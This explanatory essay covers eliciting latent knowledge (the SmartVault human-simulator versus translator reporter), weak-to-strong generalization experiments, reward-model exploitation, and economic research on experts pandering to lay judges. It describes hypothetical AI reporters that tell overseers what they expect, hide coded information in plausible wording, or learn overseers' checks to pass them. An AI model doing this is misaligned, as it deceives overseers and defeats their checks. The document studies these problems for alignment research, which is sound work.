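*Complexity* is an obvious candidate. The simulator has to contain a model of how people reason about everything, whereas the translator needs only a kind of dictionary between the predictor's concepts and ours. But the dictionary gets longer as the predictor's concepts become less like ours. If the predictor tracks atoms or fields, even "How many people are in the room?" might need a very long entry, while the model of human reasoning stays the same size. The reporter may not even have to build that model, because a predictor that has learned about a world with people in it may already contain one.

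Christiano and colleagues find a penalty on *computation time* more promising. The simulator has to reason through the evidence as a person would, while the translator can reuse reasoning the predictor has already done. The penalty helps only if the training questions are hard enough to slow the simulator down. Both reporters might fail equally on some very hard questions, such as what an encrypted message says. But Christiano and colleagues don't rule out a set of questions that would give the translator a large enough advantage.

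They also consider penalizing a reporter for relying on what the human sees, with a larger penalty for using later results from the predictor's computation. The predicted video comes at the end of that computation, and the translator should need only earlier results about the diamond itself. The breaker replies with a robber who first rigs the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the predictor has computed that he will rig the camera, it is settled that the owner will believe the diamond is safe, but not whether it will be. A reporter can therefore answer sooner, and get a smaller penalty, if it says "safe" as soon as it finds that either the diamond will be safe or the owner will think so.

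Developers could also penalize reporters that work with many predictors, since the translator's dictionary fits one particular predictor, while a simulator works with any predictor that outputs a video. But a simulator could quickly check which predictor it is connected to and give nonsense answers if that predictor is the wrong one.

The most intricate proposal is to look for inconsistencies in the answers across many situations. Suppose some harmless-looking action makes tampering much more likely. The predictor gives tampering a 49 percent chance and a successful defence of the diamond 1 percent, so the diamond looks safe about half the time. People don't know what the action does and give each event a 1 percent chance. When the diamond looks safe, a simulator of these people assigns each explanation a probability of about half. Over many runs, it reports tampering in about 25 percent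 of cases and a successful defence in another 25 percent, but almost never both. If the two events were unrelated, they would coincide in about 6 percent of cases. An inspector could notice this gap and suspect that the answers come from human guesswork rather than from the predictor.

The breaker responds by proposing a reporter that learns which checks people apply and adjusts its answers to pass them. Christiano and colleagues consider this response far from conclusive, because the adjustments take computation and direct translation might take less.

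### The prize proposals

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for new ideas. According to its *ELK prize results*, ARC received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, totalling $274,000. A proposal could win a prize by overcoming the counterexamples ARC had already listed, even if ARC then found a new one.

Several people suggested rewarding reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state. For example, the video could look the same whether the diamond is safe or someone has stolen the diamond and hacked the camera. The translator would answer differently in these two situations while the simulator would give the same answer, so the reward should favour the translator.

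Alignment Research Center replied that a reporter can use the predictor's state as a random seed, the starting number from which a computer generates random-looking choices. If a person watching the video would put the chance of a hack at 10 percent, the reporter uses the seed to answer "hacked" in a tenth of such cases. Its answers vary with the predictor's state and remain plausible to a human, but they don't indicate which cameras have actually been hacked. Because of this problem, the best proposals of this kind received an honourable mention but not a prize.

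A more popular idea was to reward answers that help another AI with a task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state. Randomized answers might be of little use for that. But the reporter could put a code into its choice of words, or into its answers to questions people can't check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. The other AI could learn to read the code whether or not the answers were true. Banning unusual wording and irrelevant questions would help, but ARC thinks a reporter might still be able to encode enough information in the details of a plausible story.

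The robber's screen suggests a different test. Suppose he raises it faster on each attempt, until on the tenth it goes up between frames. A simulator reports a theft nine times and then reports that the diamond is safe, while a translator's answers hardly change. Developers could therefore penalize a reporter whose answers jump between similar situations. To do that, they need to know which situations are similar, and the predictor's internal state may be a poor guide. If the predictor stores its conclusions as sentences, adding the word "not" barely alters its state even though the situation described is very different.

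Some entrants proposed training reporters in sequence. Translation may be easiest when the predictor is simple. If the predictor then becomes more complex in small steps, it might always be easier to update the translator than to replace it with a simulator. ARC connects this with a common hope among machine learning researchers that a system trained to be honest early on will stay honest. Its counterexample is a predictor that starts to use a new method alongside the old one. The new method might be difficult to translate from the start, so training would add a simulator for that part. The reporter would then answer honestly about only some of the predictor's knowledge.

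Others hoped that a model trained on the judgments of increasingly careful evaluators could extrapolate to the truth. But it might instead learn to imitate an evaluator slightly more careful than any in the training data, who would still miss some tampering.

Many of these counterexamples assume that simulating a person is much simpler or faster than translating the predictor. If it isn't, several of the remedies could work.

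### Automating science or reading the network

One objection to how Christiano and colleagues pose the problem is that training the reporter to match people's answers doesn't ensure that it reflects the predictor's actual structure. The reporter could attach the word "diamond" to any pattern in the predictor's internal activity that yields the right labels, even if the predictor uses that pattern to track something else.

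According to this objection, ELK reduces to one of two other problems. If developers want true answers even where people are ignorant, they have to find out the truth in order to supply the labels, which amounts to automating science. If they only want to know what the predictor has concluded, rightly or wrongly, they have to decode the network through *mechanistic interpretability*, the study of how networks compute their outputs. Proponents of the objection favour decoding, and suggest training the reporter on experts' interpretations of the network instead of on people's judgments of videos.

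Christiano and colleagues agree that their problem is very close to interpretability. They don't require the reporter to know more than the predictor. The reporter fails only if the predictor clearly knows a better answer to a straightforward question than the one the reporter gives. An honest reporter can therefore be wrong if a robber fools the predictor too.

But experts who decode a network also have to choose between interpretations. If a single neuron tracks the diamond, this may be fairly easy, though they would have to check that it doesn't track whether a human *thinks* there is one. When a familiar concept corresponds to a very complicated function of the network's activity, a reporter can more or less make up the structure that the experts hope to find. A reporter trained on their interpretations could also learn to predict the experts, including their mistakes. So interpretability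 gives the judges much better evidence, but the learner could still model them.

### How likely is a simulator?

The argument establishes that good answers on questions people can check don't guarantee honest answers on the rest, but not that ordinary training would produce a simulator. Christiano and colleagues themselves find it plausible that the simplest approach would work, because the predictor already has to understand the situation and translating that understanding may be the most natural way to answer. The breaker wins by describing one possible case, so even many wins are little evidence of how often such cases occur. To estimate that, researchers would have to train models on flawed labels and look for knowledge in the models' activations that their answers leave out.

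Christiano and colleagues would train many reporters in different ways if they had to deal with a powerful system at short notice, and would treat a plan as dangerous if any of them reported tampering. At least one reporter would have to notice the problem, but the others could all be simulators. In 2021 Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50 percent, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25 percent.

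ARC has since turned to more basic questions about how to explain what a network does. In a home-page statement that Longterm Wiki reproduces, it describes its current goal as "outperforming random sampling" at understanding the outputs of neural networks, meaning that it hopes to learn more by analysing a network than by running it on many random inputs. ARC calls its search for formal explanations of networks' behaviour the most promising approach to its broader agenda, and still refers readers to the 2021 report for that agenda.

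## The case that a knowledgeable learner outgrows its judge's errors

A language model learns a good deal about tax brackets from predicting text, before anyone judges its answers. On the hopeful view, the judges only need to show it what people want, such as a correct answer about take-home pay, and even rather poor verdicts could do that. If the model then answers from what it learned from text, it will be right on some questions where its judges were wrong. Researchers call it *weak-to-strong generalization* when a more capable model ends up more accurate than the weaker supervisor whose labels it learned from.

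### Small models in place of lay judges

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested the idea at OpenAI with a small language model standing in for the lay judge. For each task they did three things:

1. They trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples. It got some of these wrong.
2. They trained a large model, the *student*, on the small model's labels.
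3. They trained a copy of the large model on correct labels, to see how well it could do the task.

They then calculated how much of the gap the student had recovered. If the small model scores 60 percent, the student 70 and the copy trained on correct labels 80, the student has recovered half the gap. A student that only reproduced its supervisor's answers would recover none of it.

All the models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest. The student had to answer yes-or-no questions on subjects such as ethics and common sense, solve chess puzzles, and predict which of two answers a person had preferred in the data used to train ChatGPT's reward models.

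| Task | Share of the gap recovered by ordinary training | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding confidence, which took the largest student of the smallest supervisor from about 25% to nearly 80% |
| Chess puzzles | Close to 0% with the smallest supervisors, but over 40% in some cases where supervisor and student were closer in size | Training a series of models, each on labels from the next smaller one |
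| Predicting which answer people prefer | About 10%, and almost never over 20% | First training the student to predict the text of the answers, which added 10 to 20 points |

Students outperformed their supervisors in nearly every combination of sizes. Larger students recovered more of the gap on the language questions, but in chess they recovered less of it from a given supervisor.

Ordinary training teaches the student to match every label, including the wrong ones. Burns and colleagues therefore added a *confidence term* to the training objective, which strengthens the student's own predictions even where they contradict the label. On the language questions, this made large students copy fewer mistakes but made small students slightly worse. Presumably it would also entrench the student's own confident mistakes.

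Burns and colleagues also found that training a model on flawed labels made the correct answers easier to read off its internal activations, which fits the idea that poor labels mainly show a model what the task is. They measured this with *probes*, simple classifiers that read an answer off those activations. Probes trained on correct labels reached 72 percent accuracy on average. When the model was first trained on flawed labels, the same kind of probe reached 78 percent, not far from the 82 percent they got by training the whole model on correct labels.

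The poor result on predicting preferences is the most relevant to RLHF, which depends on a reward model. But the "correct" labels in that task were people's own preferences, so a student that recovered the whole gap would predict people's verdicts as well as a model of its size can, including their verdicts in favour of wrong answers. The 10 percent therefore measures how far a large model outgrows a small model's mistakes about human preferences. Testing whether it outgrows people's mistakes about tax would require comparing its answers with correct ones.

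### Which mistakes the student copies

After ordinary training, students often agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were correct. If a supervisor answers 70 percent of yes-or-no questions correctly, a perfect student would agree with it 70 percent of the time. A student that agrees 80 percent of the time must therefore share at least a third of the supervisor's mistakes.

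Larger students copied fewer of their supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did, although they have more capacity to copy them. Burns and colleagues suggest that a pretrained model can't easily fit the errors of a smaller one, at least from limited data. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, though, its accuracy at predicting preferences often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data, seemingly because it learned the task first and the supervisor's mistakes afterwards.

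Burns and colleagues also created supervisors whose errors they could control. In one experiment, the supervisor used only some of the internal features available to the student. The student could reproduce that supervisor's answers exactly and hardly improved on them. When they instead flipped correct labels at random until the labels were as inaccurate as that supervisor's, the student became much more accurate than its labels. Finally, they added random errors to the labels of a supervisor that the student could reproduce. The student recovered roughly that supervisor's original accuracy, so it had removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

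They then made copying as easy as possible by adding to every question the asker's opinion that the answer was correct, or incorrect, and a request for the student's view. The stated opinion was always the supervisor's label, so repeating it was an easier way to match the labels than answering the question. The share of the gap recovered fell from about 20 percent to almost zero with ordinary training, and from about 80 percent to about 5 percent with the confidence term.

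The man with the raise also includes his opinion in his question. If he judges the answers too, as users of chat applications sometimes do, his opinion predicts his verdict. The experiment therefore fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that training on askers' own verdicts produces more agreement, although the experiment used labels rather than preference comparisons.

### How much error gets through

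A student can end up more accurate than its labels, even though training pushes it to match them. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024) explain how this can happen for tasks with numerical answers in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*.

Let $f$ be the true answers, $g$ the judge's and $s$ the student's, and let $d$ be the average squared difference between two sets of answers. The student can't learn just any set of answers. Its options depend on the concepts it acquired in pretraining, and training picks the option closest to the judge's answers. If the truth is among the options, and if the average of any two options is also an option, then

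$$d(s,f) \le d(g,f) - d(s,g)$$

The student's error is smaller than the judge's by at least $d(s,g)$, the *misfit* between the student and its labels. A student that fits its labels perfectly is no more accurate than the judge.

The proof is a version of Pythagoras's theorem. The student's options can be drawn as a flat floor, with the truth as a point on the floor and the judge as a point above it. Training puts the student directly below the judge. The line from the judge to the student meets the line from the student to the truth at a right angle, so the squared distance from judge to truth is the sum of the other two squared distances. The gain therefore equals the misfit exactly. If the options have some other shape, the gain can be larger.

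The lower bound on the learner's gain describes training fairly well when only the last layer of a network is adjusted, but less well when the whole network changes. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend the result to classification. They also drop the condition about averages by combining several models, which adds an error that vanishes as the number of models grows. In experiments on synthetic and real data, Charikar and his co-authors found that the gain closely matched the misfit.

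Suppose two judges score answers. Judge A's scores are 2 points too high or too low depending on his mood, and 1 point too high or too low depending on the length of the answer. Judge B's scores are off by 1 point for mood and 2 for length. If mood and length vary independently, both judges have an average squared error of 5. The student sees only the text, which shows the length of an answer but not the judge's mood.

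| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error from mood | 4 | 1 |
| Squared error from length | 1 | 4 |
| Judge's total error | 5 | 5 |
| Error of a student that can represent the truth | 1 | 4 |
| Error of a student whose squared error would be 2 even with correct labels | 3 | 6 |

The student can't represent the mood error, so it filters that error out, but it learns the length error in full. Although the two judges are equally accurate, B's student has four times the error of A's.

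The numbers in the last row come from Li and Cai (2026), *Accuracy Is Not Value*, and are for a student that can't quite represent the truth. B's student is now worse than B. They show that, in general, a judge's accuracy doesn't determine the student's accuracy. The student's error can lie anywhere from what it would be with correct labels to that amount plus all of the judge's error, depending on which errors the student can represent. An inconsistent judge with no bias may be a better teacher than a more consistent one with a small bias.

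### Why it is hard to pick the right judges

Developers can measure the misfit without knowing any correct answers, since they have both the student's answers and the judge's. If they know that the student can represent the truth, they can use the misfit to work out how much the student has improved on the judge, but not how wrong it still is. An improvement of 4 leaves an error of 1 if the judge's error was 5, and an error of 6 if it was 10.

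If the student may be unable to represent the truth, developers can't be sure that it improved on the judge. Li and Cai construct two cases that have the same questions, judges' answers and students, and differ only in the truth. Training on a certain judge's labels makes the student worse than the judge by 1 in one case and better by 3 in the other. A developer can't tell which case they are in, however many unlabelled questions they have.

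Comparing judges with each other doesn't solve the problem either, because their disagreements reveal only the errors they don't all share. If every judge makes the mistake about tax brackets, they will agree about the raise, and a developer who treats agreement as a sign of quality will trust them most where they are all wrong.

The remedy is to use some questions with known correct answers. Li and Cai find that the number needed to choose well among judges depends at most on how many judges the developer is comparing, not on how complex the student is. So a modest set might be enough, but only if it includes the kinds of questions the judges get wrong. Their proofs assume squared error and a student that learns linearly from its labels, and all their experiments use synthetic data.

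### Whether a model can represent human mistakes

Whether a model outgrows lay judges' mistakes depends on whether it can represent them. Careless slips follow no pattern in the text, so they average out. A preference for long answers and the mistake about tax brackets are simple rules that a model can easily learn, and the tax mistake probably appears in its pretraining text.

Burns and colleagues give a reason to doubt that their results will carry over to human supervisors. Their student models had not been pretrained to imitate small language models, but language models learn from a vast amount of human writing and may be much better at predicting human mistakes. A student trained by human judges could therefore learn to imitate them, including their mistakes. Burns and colleagues suggest testing this with third-grade children as the supervisors.

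The researchers also worried that the pretraining text may already contain people's correct answers to many of the test questions, which would make those answers unusually easy to bring out. They checked this with image models pretrained on unlabelled pictures. An older model, AlexNet, labelled the training images and was right about 57 percent of the time. The better of the two students trained on those labels reached 64 percent. With correct labels it reached 75 percent, so AlexNet's labels were enough to recover about 42 percent of the gap. A student can therefore outperform its teacher without having seen the answers before.

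Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, examined whether a student gains more from a supervisor that makes different mistakes from its own. They paired four small language models with three larger ones and trained each pair on 15 tasks. Their measure of similarity adjusts for chance agreement. For example, two independent models that each answer 90 percent of yes-or-no questions correctly will agree on 82 percent. If they agree on 91 percent, which is halfway between 82 and 100, their similarity is 0.5.

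The students gained more on tasks where they resembled their supervisors less. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, but some of it arose because the supervisors had already trained for the tasks and started out more accurate than the students. After Goel and colleagues controlled for this difference in accuracy, the correlation was −0.35. They didn't vary similarity experimentally, so they can't say that similarity itself reduced the gains.

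The average results show how much a student can correct:

| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Supervisor | 79.2% |
| Student after training on the supervisor's labels | 82.5% |
| Student after training on correct labels | 86.3% |

By Burns and colleagues' measure, these students recovered about 46 percent of the gap. The student with flawed labels corrected 72 percent of the supervisor's mistakes on questions that a student with correct labels got right. It also learned something new from the supervisor, since it was right on 42 percent of the questions that the supervisor got right and the student with correct labels got wrong.

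That is an encouraging result for lay judges, who often know things the expert doesn't. The man with the raise knows whether he receives income-tested benefits, which affects the answer. But Goel and colleagues compared 130 language models and found that the mistakes of more capable models are more alike. If developers replace lay judges with other AI models, as many now do for part of the training, the judge and the student may increasingly get the same questions wrong.

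### Learning which labels to trust

Developers can try to remove wrong labels before training instead of relying on the student to ignore them. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) train a small network to estimate whether a weak model's answer is correct, using the weak model's internal activations at the end of the answer. They train this network on questions with known answers, then use it to select the most trustworthy of the weak model's labels for another set of questions. The student trains only on the selected labels.

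The method worked well on multiple-choice questions about general knowledge. In one pairing, the weak model was 43 percent accurate and the student started at 73.8 percent. Training on a random selection of the weak model's labels raised the student's accuracy to 74.7 percent, training on the trusted labels raised it to 80.9 percent, and training on correct labels raised it to 81.2 percent.

In chess, one student solved 44.1 percent of puzzles with the weak model's trusted labels, against 39.9 percent with the same number of correct labels. Most of this advantage came from the choice of puzzles. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues kept the selected puzzles but replaced the weak model's moves with the official solutions, the student still solved 43.6 percent. About 95 percent of the trusted labels were correct, so the student had few mistakes to outgrow.

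The trust network also worked on new sets of questions in the same format, but it did worse when the format changed, for instance from multiple choice to chess. That is a drawback for developers who want to move from questions they can check to questions they can't. Nobody can read a human judge's internal activations this way, so developers would need some outward sign of reliability, such as the judge's stated confidence. In the chess experiment, choosing labels by the weak model's stated confidence left the largest student at 33.4 percent, compared with 38.1 percent when labels were chosen at random. A person who is wrong about tax brackets may also be confident. Uzunoğlu and colleagues leave noisy human labels to future work.

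### Matching labels and maximizing approval

The student models in Burns and colleagues' experiments learned by imitating their supervisors' labels. Once such a student matches its labels, it can't improve its training score any further, and even a student that imitates its supervisor perfectly, errors included, is as accurate as the supervisor. In RLHF, the reward model also learns by imitation, but the answering model can keep raising its score by finding answers that the reward model overrates.

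Suppose a reward model gives a score of 1 to correct answers and 0 to most wrong ones, but one answer in a hundred is wrong in a way that the judges liked and scores 2. The reward model scores the other 99 percent correctly. Best-of-N selection, which keeps the highest-scoring of N answers, still returns an overrated answer about 10 percent of the time when N is 10, 63 percent when N is 100 and over 99 percent when N is 500.

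The misfit theorem gives no guarantee here, because it compares average errors over one fixed set of cases. A reward model that has filtered out most of its judges' mistakes will have a small average error on ordinary answers, but training the answering model to maximize reward moves it towards unusual answers, where the reward model's error may be much larger. The mistakes that remain are also the ones a model can represent, so the answering model may be able to exploit them systematically. The penalty for drift limits this exploitation but doesn't remove the incentive for it.

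Reinforcement learning doesn't always create this problem. Uzunoğlu and colleagues used it to train student models in mathematics, and the models improved about 90 percent as much as they would have with correct labels. But those problems have a definite final answer, so there is less room for an answer that only looks good than there is in a letter about a raise.

Training a model to maximize a reward model's scores can also spread a correction, if the reward model avoids its judges' mistake about tax brackets and scores the correction above the refusal letter. Burns and colleagues measured how accurately their students predicted preferences, but they didn't train another model to maximize those predictions. They list as an open question whether a student that generalizes well would remain accurate under such training.

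## What happens to human experts who compete for lay approval

Doctors, lawyers and teachers depended on the approval of people who couldn't check their work long before language models existed. On one view, their record is the best guide to how lay judgment affects a source, because it shows how experts behave when their living depends on that judgment.

The worry is at least as old as Plato's *Gorgias* (trans. W. R. M. Lamb, 1925). Socrates says that if a doctor and a cook had to compete before boys, or men as foolish as boys, over which of them understands wholesome food, the doctor would starve to death. Later, he imagines the cook prosecuting the doctor before a jury of children. The cook reminds them that the doctor cuts, burns and starves them and makes them drink bitter medicine, while the cook has always given them nice things to eat. The doctor could truthfully reply that he did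 it all for their health, but the children would only shout louder.

In this story the children's verdict acts by selection. It drives the doctor out without changing him, and leaves his patients to a cook who knows nothing about medicine. Socrates expects the Athenians to treat him the same way, and says he would face death calmly if the cause were a lack of flattering rhetoric. Most professionals are less stubborn. A doctor who wants to keep his patients might start serving dessert himself, and he would be harder to catch than the cook because he knows medicine.

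### Why an expert who knows better might agree

Economists call it *pandering* when an expert gives the advice his audience already favours, even though he has better information that points against it. This can happen even if the audience doesn't dislike bad news, as long as people judge the adviser by his advice, because someone who is fairly sure of something tends to doubt the competence of anyone who contradicts him.

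Suppose the man with the raise is 80 percent sure it would leave him worse off. He knows that half the tax advisers in town are good and always right, and that the other half are right 60 percent of the time, but he can't tell which are which. He assumes they all say what they think. He therefore expects a good adviser to agree with him 80 percent of the time. He expects a poor one to agree 56 percent of the time, either because both are right (0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48) or because both are wrong (0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08). So if an adviser agrees, the chance that the adviser is good rises from 50 percent to 0.80/(0.80 + 0.56), or about 59 percent. If the adviser disagrees, it falls to 0.20/(0.20 + 0.44), or about 31 percent.

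A good adviser knows that the raise would leave the man better off. If the client never learns the truth, saying so costs the adviser 28 points of reputation. If the client does learn it, he will know that an adviser who agreed with him was a poor one, and his estimate of an adviser who disagreed will rise to about 63 percent. Let $q$ be the chance that he finds out. Honesty gives the adviser the better reputation on average only if

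$$0.31\,(1-q) + 0.63\,q > 0.59\,(1-q)$$

which requires $q$ to be above about 31 percent. The same calculation for other clients gives:

| How sure the client is of his mistake | Chance the adviser is good, if he agrees | Chance the adviser is good, if he disagrees | Chance of discovery needed for honesty to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | Any |
| 80% | 59% | 31% | Above 31% |
| 95% | 62% | 11% | Above 45% |

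Turning down a raise is, unfortunately, a good way never to find out.

The client's reasoning is sensible if all the advisers are honest, but they may not be. Given the 80 percent figures, a poor adviser whose analysis contradicts the client should still think the client is probably right, so he will be tempted to agree. A client who realised that poor advisers do this would think better of one who contradicted him. Kim and Ryu's *Yes-Men and No-Men* describes how people may then disobey an instruction in order to look competent. People who disagree for this reason may be no more informative than those who agree for it.

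Maskin and Tirole (2004), in *The Politician and the Judge*, apply similar reasoning to public officials. In their model, an official who wants to be re-elected may choose the popular policy even though he knows it is wrong. They find that a decision is better left to officials whom voters can't remove, such as judges, when the public knows little about it and is slow to learn how it turned out.

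The problem also arises when only one person does the judging. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) examines workers whose supervisors evaluate them subjectively. As Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men* explains the model, a boss needs to estimate some number, such as the best setting for a design. An employee can work to get a good estimate, and the boss already has a rougher one. If nobody will ever learn the right number, the boss can only reward the employee for coming close to his estimate.

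Paying an employee according to how close her answer is to her boss's own estimate works if she has no idea what he thinks, because an accurate answer is her best bet for landing near his. But if her analysis gives 100 and he has let slip that he expects about 120, she earns more by moving her answer towards 120, and he loses the information he was paying for. Prendergast shows that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay altogether so that its workers stay honest. Like the human simulator in the SmartVault, the employee works out what her judge believes and reports that, and she needn't be a flatterer to do so.

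An adviser can pander even to a client whose interests he largely shares. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) considers an adviser who agrees with the client about the value of each project but ignores the value to the client of doing none of them. For example, an architect might know that a plain extension would suit a family best, but expect them to reject it and build nothing. He therefore recommends a loft conversion, which looks better to them. Che and colleagues show that advisers may recommend the better-looking project even when both sides would gain more from another.

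### When the customer can't tell afterwards

Economists call something a *credence good* if the buyer can't judge its quality even after using it. Many repairs and medical treatments are credence goods, and so is a lot of advice.

Suppose a driver hears a rattle, and the mechanic finds a loose bolt. He could tighten it for 20 dollars or replace the whole part for 400. Either repair stops the rattle, so the driver can't tell from the result whether he needed the new part. An honest mechanic therefore can't prove his honesty by his results. He has to compete on what customers notice, such as the price, the waiting room and the thoroughness of the explanation, and a mechanic who puts his effort into those things will do better than one who puts it into the diagnosis. This happens even if the driver has no opinion about the repair, but if he has one, the mechanic can also pander to it.

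Antibiotics for colds combine the two problems. Most colds are viral, so antibiotics don't help, but the patient usually recovers within a week or two and may credit the pills. Martinez and colleagues (2018) examined ratings from more than 8,000 online consultations for respiratory infections in the United States. About 91 percent of patients who got an antibiotic gave the doctor the top rating, compared with 86 percent of those who got a different prescription and 73 percent of those who got no prescription.

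Sicker patients may have received more antibiotics, and doctors who prescribe readily may also be more agreeable in other ways, so the prescription may not explain the whole gap. The relationship between prescribing and satisfaction was much weaker across English general practices. Ashworth and colleagues (2016) estimated that a practice prescribing 25 percent fewer antibiotics would score up to one percentage point lower on satisfaction. That might still lower its rank by several places, because most practices score about the same. Neither study measured whether doctors prescribed more in order to raise their scores.

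Teaching gives a cleaner test, because universities can measure what students know later. Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, used records from the US Air Force Academy, which assigns students to professors at random and gives everyone in a course the same exam. Professors whose students did well in the introductory course tended to get better ratings at the time, but those students tended to do worse in the more advanced courses that followed. Carrell and West suggest that some professors taught to the exam while others taught for deeper understanding, which made the first course harder.

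Braga, Paccagnella and Pellizzari (2014) found a similar pattern at Bocconi University in Milan, where professors who improved students' later results got lower ratings on average. The ratings also varied with the weather. Older reviews, by contrast, had found that students of highly rated teachers did better on the final exam of the same course. Uttl, White and Gonzalez (2017) reanalysed that research and found that the relationship almost vanished once they allowed for the unreliability of small studies. Even if the relationship were real, it would be compatible with the Air Force Academy results, because an exam at the end of the course comes too early to show what Carrell and West measured.

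These studies of teaching show that ratings reward the wrong thing, but not that professors respond to that incentive. A professor whose promotion depends on ratings does have an obvious reason to.

### Competing to sound sure

In an experiment reported in *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, Radzevick and Moore (2011) had people sell advice to others. The sellers were overconfident, which helped them sell, and competing with other sellers made them even more overconfident.

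A *New Scientist* report on Moore's work, excerpted in both *Being An Expert Doesn’t Make You Look Like An Expert. This Does* (2011) and Crossing Wall Street's *Humans prefer cockiness to expertise*, describes an experiment in which volunteers earned cash for guessing people's weights from photographs. In each of eight rounds, they bought advice from one of four other volunteers. Advisers who sounded more confident found more buyers from the start, and the advisers' answers became increasingly precise over the rounds. In later rounds, buyers avoided advisers who had been wrong, but their preference for confidence outweighed this. When each buyer had only one adviser and chose only whether to buy, the escalation disappeared.

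This is the closest experiments have come to showing an audience shape an expert. The advisers learned that extra precision sold, but they learned nothing about weights that would justify it.

Moore notes that precision and expertise often go together, so it can make sense for buyers to follow the most confident person. But confidence stops being a reliable sign of expertise when the reward for it becomes large enough. Wake Forest University (2001) reported an experiment in which college students read fictional financial advisers' forecasts for 24 fictional stocks. Two thirds of the students said they would rather hire the overconfident adviser.

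Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, tested whether people stop rewarding confidence once they can see who is right. They again asked people to guess weights from photographs, but used fictional advisers so they could set confidence and accuracy separately. The confident advisers claimed to be about 95 percent sure on average, and the cautious ones about 30 percent. Half of each kind were right five times in a row, and the other half were wrong all five times.

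In the first study, 184 participants learned the true weight after each of those guesses and rated the advisers' credibility on a five-point scale. The confident adviser scored higher than the cautious one when their guesses were right (4.0 versus 3.7), but lower when they were wrong (2.2 versus 2.8).

In the second study, 377 participants either got this feedback free, got none, or could buy it for one lottery ticket per photograph, when a perfect guess earned two. Sah and colleagues also measured how far each participant moved towards the adviser's estimate, where 0 means not at all and 1 means all the way:

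| Feedback on the adviser's accuracy | Movement towards a confident adviser | Movement towards a cautious adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| For sale | 0.77 | 0.54 |

When feedback was free, people moved much further towards the advice of accurate advisers than inaccurate ones, and the difference between confident and cautious advisers was small enough to be due to chance. Without feedback, confidence had a large effect and accuracy had none, because nobody could tell which advisers were accurate.

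When participants had to pay for feedback, fewer than half ever bought any. Those with a confident adviser bought it 0.6 times out of five on average, and those with a cautious adviser 1.6 times. People therefore follow an adviser who exaggerates more closely and are also less likely to check the advice. Participants who never bought feedback gave their advisers rather low credibility ratings but still moved 0.83 of the way towards the confident ones, so asking people whom they trust may not reveal who influences them.

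Five confident errors in a row are unusually easy to notice, and real clients seldom learn the right answer within minutes. Still, the experiment refutes the idea that laypeople simply like bluster. Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* reports that participants in research by Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons preferred advisers who seemed confident in themselves, but generally rated advice that gave a probability or a range of outcomes at least as highly as advice that gave a single definite answer. So a forecaster who firmly says there is a 70 percent chance of rain may be rated as highly as one who firmly says it will rain. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* (Palmeira and Heath, 2025) found that more reflective people see a moderately confident adviser as more expert than a highly confident one, except when the situation is fairly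 certain.

Punishing advisers for overconfidence may not make them more cautious, according to four experiments and a survey of professional advisers that Van Zant reports in *Strategically Overconfident (To a Fault)*. Advisers were more overconfident than people who made the same judgments privately, and this remained true after recipients had punished them for it. They claimed more certainty than they privately felt when they knew that others would assess their competence and when looking competent served their interests. Van Zant suggests that advisers may have become so used to inflating their confidence that they keep doing it where it hurts them. If so, advisers can keep a habit that one audience rewarded even when a new audience punishes it, and an employer who starts penalising overconfidence may have to wait some time before advisers become more candid.

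### Choosing the adviser who agrees

In *'Identify the Expert'*, Alysandratos, Boukouras and colleagues (2023) showed people advisers' answers without any tone, credentials or arguments. They gave 600 people in England and Wales ten economics questions, each with two possible answers. Participants answered every question themselves and saw the answers of two computerized advisers. The Expert always gave the answer that most academic economists endorsed. The Populist gave the answer that had been more popular with 120 laypeople in a pilot study, and was right on four of the ten questions.

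The participants didn't know which adviser was which, but they knew how accurate each one was and how the Populist chose its answers. They then picked one to answer the questions for them, earning £3.15 for the Expert or £1.05 for the Populist. Only 32.5 percent picked the Expert, compared with the 50 percent expected from random choice.

A second group of participants also learned their own scores, which is enough to identify the Expert in most cases. Suppose a participant got five questions right, and agreed with one adviser on five questions and with the other on seven. The Expert is always right, so she agreed with the Expert on exactly the five she got right, and the other adviser is the Populist. But only 42 percent of this group picked the Expert. A third group saw another person's answers and score instead of their own, so their pride was not at stake, and 34 percent picked the Expert.

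Most participants seem to have followed a simpler rule and picked whoever agreed with them more as the expert. Excluding ties, 85 percent of choices in the first group fit this rule. It works well only for people who know the subject, and many participants couldn't tell whether they did. On one question, average confidence was over 80 percent, but fewer than 30 percent of participants were right. The third group's poor result suggests that vanity wasn't the main problem, since people followed the rule even when the answers belonged to a stranger.

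The Populist is the pandering adviser from the earlier calculation without any knowledge of its own, yet it beat an expert who was never wrong. In real life, though, a client can ask for reasons. An expert who had explained why the popular answers were mistaken might have won more people over, just as a worked sum might persuade the man with the raise.

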